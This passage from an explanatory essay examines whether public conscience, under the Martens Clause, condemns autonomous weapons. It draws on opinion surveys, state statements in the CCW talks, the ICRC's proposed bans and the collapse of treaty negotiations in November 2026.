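| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Views on using "autonomous weapons systems", after a note that the UN was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications" | 56% |

The totals agree closely, but some of the subgroups behind them are small, and opinion varies widely between countries. Carpenter found 73% opposition among active-duty military personnel, but that figure probably rests on very few people, because they are such a small share of the population. The Open Roboethics sample averages about 20 people per country. In the Ipsos poll, opposition was highest in Russia, at 69%, while 60% of respondents in India and 47% in China were in favour. India and China have over a third of the world's people, so the result would have been much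 closer if countries had been weighted by population.

Later Ipsos surveys for Human Rights Watch found about 61% opposed to autonomous weapons, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In the 2020 survey, 66% of the opponents, or about 40% of all respondents, said that the weapons would "cross a moral line". In the 2015 survey, 34% of all respondents rejected the weapons because they believed humans should always make life-and-death decisions. If conscience means a sense of moral duty, as Asaro holds, these surveys show that a large minority of respondents object on grounds of conscience, as part of a majority that objects for various reasons.

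### What happens when people hear a reason

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was. He asked some Americans a plain question, and 48% opposed the weapons while 38% supported them. Others first read that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz (2016) concludes in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that opposition depends on context and that it is "too early" to say the weapons violate the public conscience. *The Colgate Maroon-News* reports him saying in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that moral qualms also faded when people heard that adversaries were already deploying the weapons.

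Carpenter objected to this approach in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that leading questions measure how far people will depart from their morals for practical reasons, whereas a conscience is supposed to keep those reasons in check. Americans become more willing to accept torture when a survey question describes it as effective, yet a majority opposed it throughout the Bush years. She also complained that Horowitz had not told any respondents about possible drawbacks, such as robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. When she had asked people to explain their views in their own words, supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

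Horowitz replied that he had left out the drawbacks because her survey had already shown opposition, and he wanted to see how far that opposition extended. He added that politicians and campaigners will also frame the question in any real debate.

Carpenter seems right that protecting one's own troops is an interest rather than a dictate of conscience. But she accepts that protecting civilians is a moral argument, and Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested that argument in June 2022. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander had to strike a suspected training camp in a village, using either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one.

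With no information about accuracy, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When people read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of only about 13%. When they read that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies support of around 60%. Neither a bigger advantage in accuracy nor a promise that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made a significant further difference.

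Much of the initial aversion therefore seems to come from a belief that autonomous drones are less accurate. A separate sample of 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who hold that belief and choose the piloted drone are choosing the option they expect to kill fewer civilians.

The same experiment also contains the best evidence for the campaigners. Nearly nine in ten people still wanted a human pilot when the two drones were equally accurate, so casualties cannot explain their preference. Most of them probably weren't thinking of dignity, since 71% of a further sample of 1,037 Americans saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found a similar aversion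 across driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. That reason is close to what Human Rights Watch means by dignity, even if ordinary people don't call it that.

These reactions also appear outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of using autonomous weapons overall.

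### From human control to condemnation

Human Rights Watch relies on more than polls. It also argues that demanding human control is "effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without such control". Since almost everyone demands human control, it concludes that the public conscience must be against these weapons.

The inference works only if everyone means the same thing by control. Human Rights Watch concedes in the same passage that the term "remains to be defined", and the statements it collects from 2018 differ. Pakistan spoke of direct control and supervision at all times, the European Union of "sufficient control", and Greece of keeping commanders and operators "on the loop", which usually means they supervise a system and can intervene. A government that thinks choosing the area, the duration and the type of target gives a commander control can endorse the principle and still buy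 the swarm. People may also want human control because they distrust the software, which would be a reason to wait for better software rather than to condemn the weapon.

The newest international poll shows how wide the gap is. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, run early in the year. On a scale from 1 to 7, British respondents gave an average of 6.13 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They gave an average of 3.89, just under the midpoint of 4, when rating how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defence system to find and destroy enemy units "without human intervention". The two averages were 6.17 and 4.15 in Germany, 6.12 and 4.42 in France, and 6.14 and 4.65 in Italy.

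People who agree almost unanimously with the principle are divided about a weapon that breaks it. The autonomous system was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, and it might have done worse if the question had described an attack instead of a defence. Even so, its ratings were near the midpoint, and universal condemnation would have produced lower ones. The British sample gave an average rating of 5.52 to the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. A court that relied on that answer would have to explain why it gave less weight to the answer about the defence system.

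### How much agreement makes a dictate

No treaty sets a threshold for public agreement. A 56% majority would win a referendum, but it seems too small for a "dictate", which is a strong word and, on the independent reading, would bind states that never agreed to the rule. A reasonable standard would be a large majority in most regions, including the countries that would have to give up the weapons, that lasts for years and holds after people have heard the best case for the other side.

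Opposition to autonomous weapons has lasted, staying between 55% and about 61% in the surveys from 2013 to 2020, although these asked different people different questions. Its breadth is less impressive, given the results from India and China.

Public opinion on autonomous weapons may not be well informed. In the 2026 survey, about a quarter of the British and German respondents and a third of the French gave no rating for the autonomous defence system, although more than 90% in each country answered the question about human control. Among those who did rate the system, a belief that AI benefits society predicted the rating about four times as strongly as principled opposition to lethal autonomy did. Many people seem to have been judging AI in general. But ignorance doesn't explain the opposition. In Carpenter's 2013 results, as published by Good Authority, opposition was associated with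 education and an interest in the news, and people who were unsure leaned towards precaution.

The belief that people should keep control over killing comes closest to being a dictate of public conscience. It has overwhelming support in the European samples, and in the American experiment the preference for a human pilot persisted even when participants were told that a machine would be just as accurate. The belief that autonomous weapons are wrong no matter how few civilians they kill has much weaker support, because most participants in that experiment preferred the machine when it was slightly more accurate.

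## How states have used the clause in the Geneva talks

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW at an informal meeting of experts in 2014, and some raised the Martens Clause from the start. Brazil called the clause a "keystone" of international humanitarian law that keeps people protected when new weapons appear. Mexico said it had no doubt that the new technologies must comply with the clause's principles. Human Rights Watch later collected these and other statements in *Heed the Call*.

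Neither country had yet claimed that autonomous weapons were unlawful. A government can hold that the weapons must meet the standards of humanity and public conscience without believing that they fall short. But by 2018, both countries had joined the calls for a ban.

### The great powers and the clause

In 2015 Russia told the experts that the clause was part of customary international law. It had earlier called the clause redundant in the nuclear weapons case. The two positions are compatible on the narrow reading, in which the clause is only a reminder of existing custom, because Russia can then accept it as law without taking on new obligations.

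The United States was more explicit, saying in the same year that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, but that humanity and public conscience offer a useful framework for discussing the moral questions that automation in war raises. This treats the two standards as ethical considerations that may persuade governments without legally binding them.

In a 2017 working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, Switzerland came closest to the independent reading. It argued that conduct conflicting with the clause's principles is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. It added that the clause might create positive duties where a military action would have intolerable humanitarian consequences. Switzerland did not conclude that autonomous weapons as a class would have such consequences.

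In April 2018 the African Group told the Group of Governmental Experts that letting machines decide who lives or dies was inhumane and against public conscience, and that states should take the Martens Clause seriously. The Holy See argued at the same session that a machine could never be a morally responsible subject. In August Bonnie Docherty, the lead researcher on *Heed the Call*, presented the experts with its argument that the weapons would fail the tests of both humanity and conscience, and urged states to negotiate a ban.

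### How many states want a ban, and how many want a treaty

A ban is a stronger demand than a legally binding instrument, which could prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Campaigners counted 26 states in favour of a ban in 2018, including China, which wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development. That year the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 states, asked for a binding instrument.

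Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives the number of states ready to negotiate from the Group's draft. That November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count it made halfway through the Review Conference.

| Date | Demand | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | 26 states |
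| 2018 | A binding instrument | Non-Aligned Movement, about 120 states |
| September 2026 | Negotiations based on the Group's draft | Over 70 states |
| November 2026 | A binding instrument | 98 states |

Support for a treaty has not necessarily fallen since 2018. A bloc's statement doesn't show disagreement among its members. India, for instance, belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, but in September 2026 it asked for more deliberation and warned against the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". The 98 are also not a successor to the 26, because many governments that want a treaty don't want to prohibit every autonomous weapon.

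Judge Shahabuddeen thought that government opinion is evidence of public conscience. If so, these numbers support the view that states want legal limits, but they are much weaker evidence that states consider the weapons intolerable.

### The clause in the rolling text

In 2019 the Group adopted eleven guiding principles and affirmed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work alongside the law. In 2023 the CCW's parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, began a rolling text of these elements in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented.

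The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, includes the clause in Box II, among five general statements about the law. The clause applies to cases not covered by the CCW, its protocols or any other treaty. Its wording is almost unchanged from the CCW's preamble, which every party to the convention has already accepted. One small difference is that people "remain" protected in the draft but "shall" remain so in the preamble.

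Box III contains the prohibitions. States may not use autonomous weapons that:

- by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason;
- have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances.

Box III also forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects with these weapons, and bars states from making or acquiring systems that nobody could use lawfully. The rules on use mostly apply existing law to a new kind of weapon, and none refers to humanity or public conscience.

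The provision on human control takes the same approach, treating "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed "to ensure" that the weapons comply with international law. If a machine could one day comply just as reliably alone, the stated reason for control would disappear, but Human Rights Watch would still want a person to decide. Ethics appears only in a list of measures that states "should" take, under which commanders are to have "due regard for ethical considerations".

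By repeating the clause, states accepted that it has a place in a text on autonomous weapons. A government that supports the draft can hardly argue that later treaties have made the clause obsolete. But the draft doesn't specify whether these weapons are a case "not covered", what humanity or conscience would require if they are, or which of the three readings of the clause applies. The United States and Switzerland can therefore both accept the paragraph, even if American lawyers read it as a reminder of custom and Swiss lawyers find duties in it.

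The separation of the two boxes slightly supports the sceptics' case. If the drafters had believed that conscience already prohibits a kind of autonomous weapon, they could have listed the prohibition in Box III. Campaigners can fairly reply that a consensus draft contains only what the most reluctant government will accept, so the omission is weak evidence of what the other governments believe.

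A treaty could also weaken the Martens Clause argument, because the clause applies to cases that international agreements don't cover. If states turned the draft into a CCW protocol that let armies use autonomous weapons against tanks under certain conditions, it would be very hard to argue that the clause forbids such attacks. A political declaration would not have that effect, because it would not be a binding agreement.

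### What the Group adopted in September 2026

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the clause is very probably still in it. The July draft of the report follows the order of the December text wherever the two can be matched. Its definition is at paragraph 25 and its prohibitions start at paragraph 31, which puts the clause at paragraph 30. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, records the chair listing his main changes to that draft. He mentioned paragraphs 27 and 34 and many later ones, but not paragraph 30.

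Some doubt remains because delegations kept negotiating until the following night. A week later, Austria complained that a few of them had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The delegations do not seem to have fought over the clause. Ten of them, including Switzerland and France, gave their first reactions on 3 September, and none mentioned it, not even Brazil, which had called it a keystone twelve years earlier. The chair had asked them to be brief, so this is only weak evidence, but several did raise other complaints. Austria and Brazil regretted that the chair had removed a paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing, and Armenia wanted something on arms transfers.

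Nor did Russia, China, India or the United States when they discussed the finished report the next week at a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The most likely explanation is that the clause was familiar language that no government thought would disadvantage it. Panama, however, regretted that the report lacked some elements on "ethical considerations". The Group appears to have kept the old formula about humanity and conscience while cutting at least some of the newer language about ethics.

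Türkiye agreed to the elements but denied that they created new legal obligations. In a statement that the United Nations transcribed on the day of adoption, its delegate said that accepting sentences with "must" in them did not mean acknowledging "settled rules of customary international law", and that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. A lawyer citing the report as *opinio juris* would have to address this statement, at least as regards Türkiye.

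The report did make progress on what counts as an autonomous weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the new definition, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, without its operator intervening. Before the adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that a system is still autonomous if personnel choose only a category of targets and the system decides which objects within it to attack.

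The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would fall within this definition if its operators programmed it to find propane tanks and it selected the tank. Schmitt's description of semi-autonomous weapons had left that uncertain. The definition only identifies the weapons to which any future rules would apply, and doesn't make the drone unlawful.

### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

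Since 2021, the ICRC has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed or used to apply force against people, a ban on those whose effects nobody can adequately understand or predict, and restrictions on all others. The restrictions would cover the type of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the presence of civilians, and would require that a person be able to intervene.

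The ICRC based its proposed ban on anti-personnel systems partly on ethics. It holds that sensors and software should not replace human decisions about life and death, which is close to the dignity argument. It also argues, on more practical legal grounds, that a machine may not recognise when a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight and is therefore no longer a lawful target.

The ICRC treats the ethical objection as a reason to make a rule. This is a more careful appeal to humanity and conscience than the claim that the Martens Clause already forbids autonomous weapons.

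A ban limited to anti-personnel systems is hard to justify on grounds of dignity. A drone that attacks a tank is targeting an object, but it kills the crew without anyone weighing the worth of their lives, just as it would kill soldiers on foot. The distinction makes more sense on practical grounds, because a machine can recognise a tank more easily than it can recognise a surrender.

The December 2025 text does not ban anti-personnel systems. Its prohibition on targeting protects civilians but not soldiers. The closest provision to a ban advises states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", with the stated aim of reducing harm to civilians. At a consultation in January 2026, some observers asked for an explicit ban (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

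The ICRC tried again before the final session, recommending in a working paper (ICRC, 2026) that any future treaty prohibit systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and limit other systems to targets that are military objectives "by nature". Tanks and warships meet that test, while a civilian building becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, for instance when troops move into it. Propane tanks at a gas station are not military objectives by nature, so this rule would have made the attack in Zaporizhzhia unlawful even if soldiers had been using the fuel.

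The chair's revision of 3 September did not add a ban on anti-personnel systems. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, had just renewed their joint appeal for a treaty, warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 3 December, after the Review Conference, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog still urged states to "revisit" the ban.

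### The Review Conference of November 2026

Guterres recommended in 2023 that states conclude a treaty by 2026. When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, they had not agreed to negotiate one.

Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The seven included the two countries that had praised the clause in 2014, which were now among the leaders of the push for a treaty.

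Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, since humanitarian law already applied in full. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It also expected autonomous weapons to offer big advantages in complying with the law. Reuters reported in March that the United States also opposed new binding rules because it considered existing law sufficient. At the September meeting, the US delegate spoke of a multi-year mandate and more technical work but did not endorse a treaty.

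The talks broke down early on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. According to The Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate for a binding treaty. All 128 parties had to agree, so the majority settled for a mandate that asks states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The Guardian noted that this instrument might not be legally binding.

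The work will continue until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the Group also works by consensus, so a government that refused a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a treaty recommendation in 2028.

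The gap that campaigners want the clause to fill therefore remains open. Sceptics can also use the outcome. They can treat the majority's demand for a treaty as a sign of the law many states would like to have, as the International Court of Justice did with the requests for a nuclear weapons convention in 1996.

### Other ways to a treaty

Some governments have looked for a way around the consensus rule. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The conference would get negotiations started but would probably still have to adopt the protocol by consensus.

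The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so it could open negotiations over Russia's objection, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. Three weeks later, campaigners counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument. States evidently support a resolution more readily than a treaty. The Assembly's earlier resolution 80/57 reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a principle that even opponents of a ban accept.

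Moving the talks would also have drawbacks. Russia called using another forum "counterproductive". South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned that spreading the talks over several forums could deepen divisions. India prefers the CCW because the major military powers take part in it. A treaty made elsewhere would bind only the states that joined it. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the CCW, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined them.
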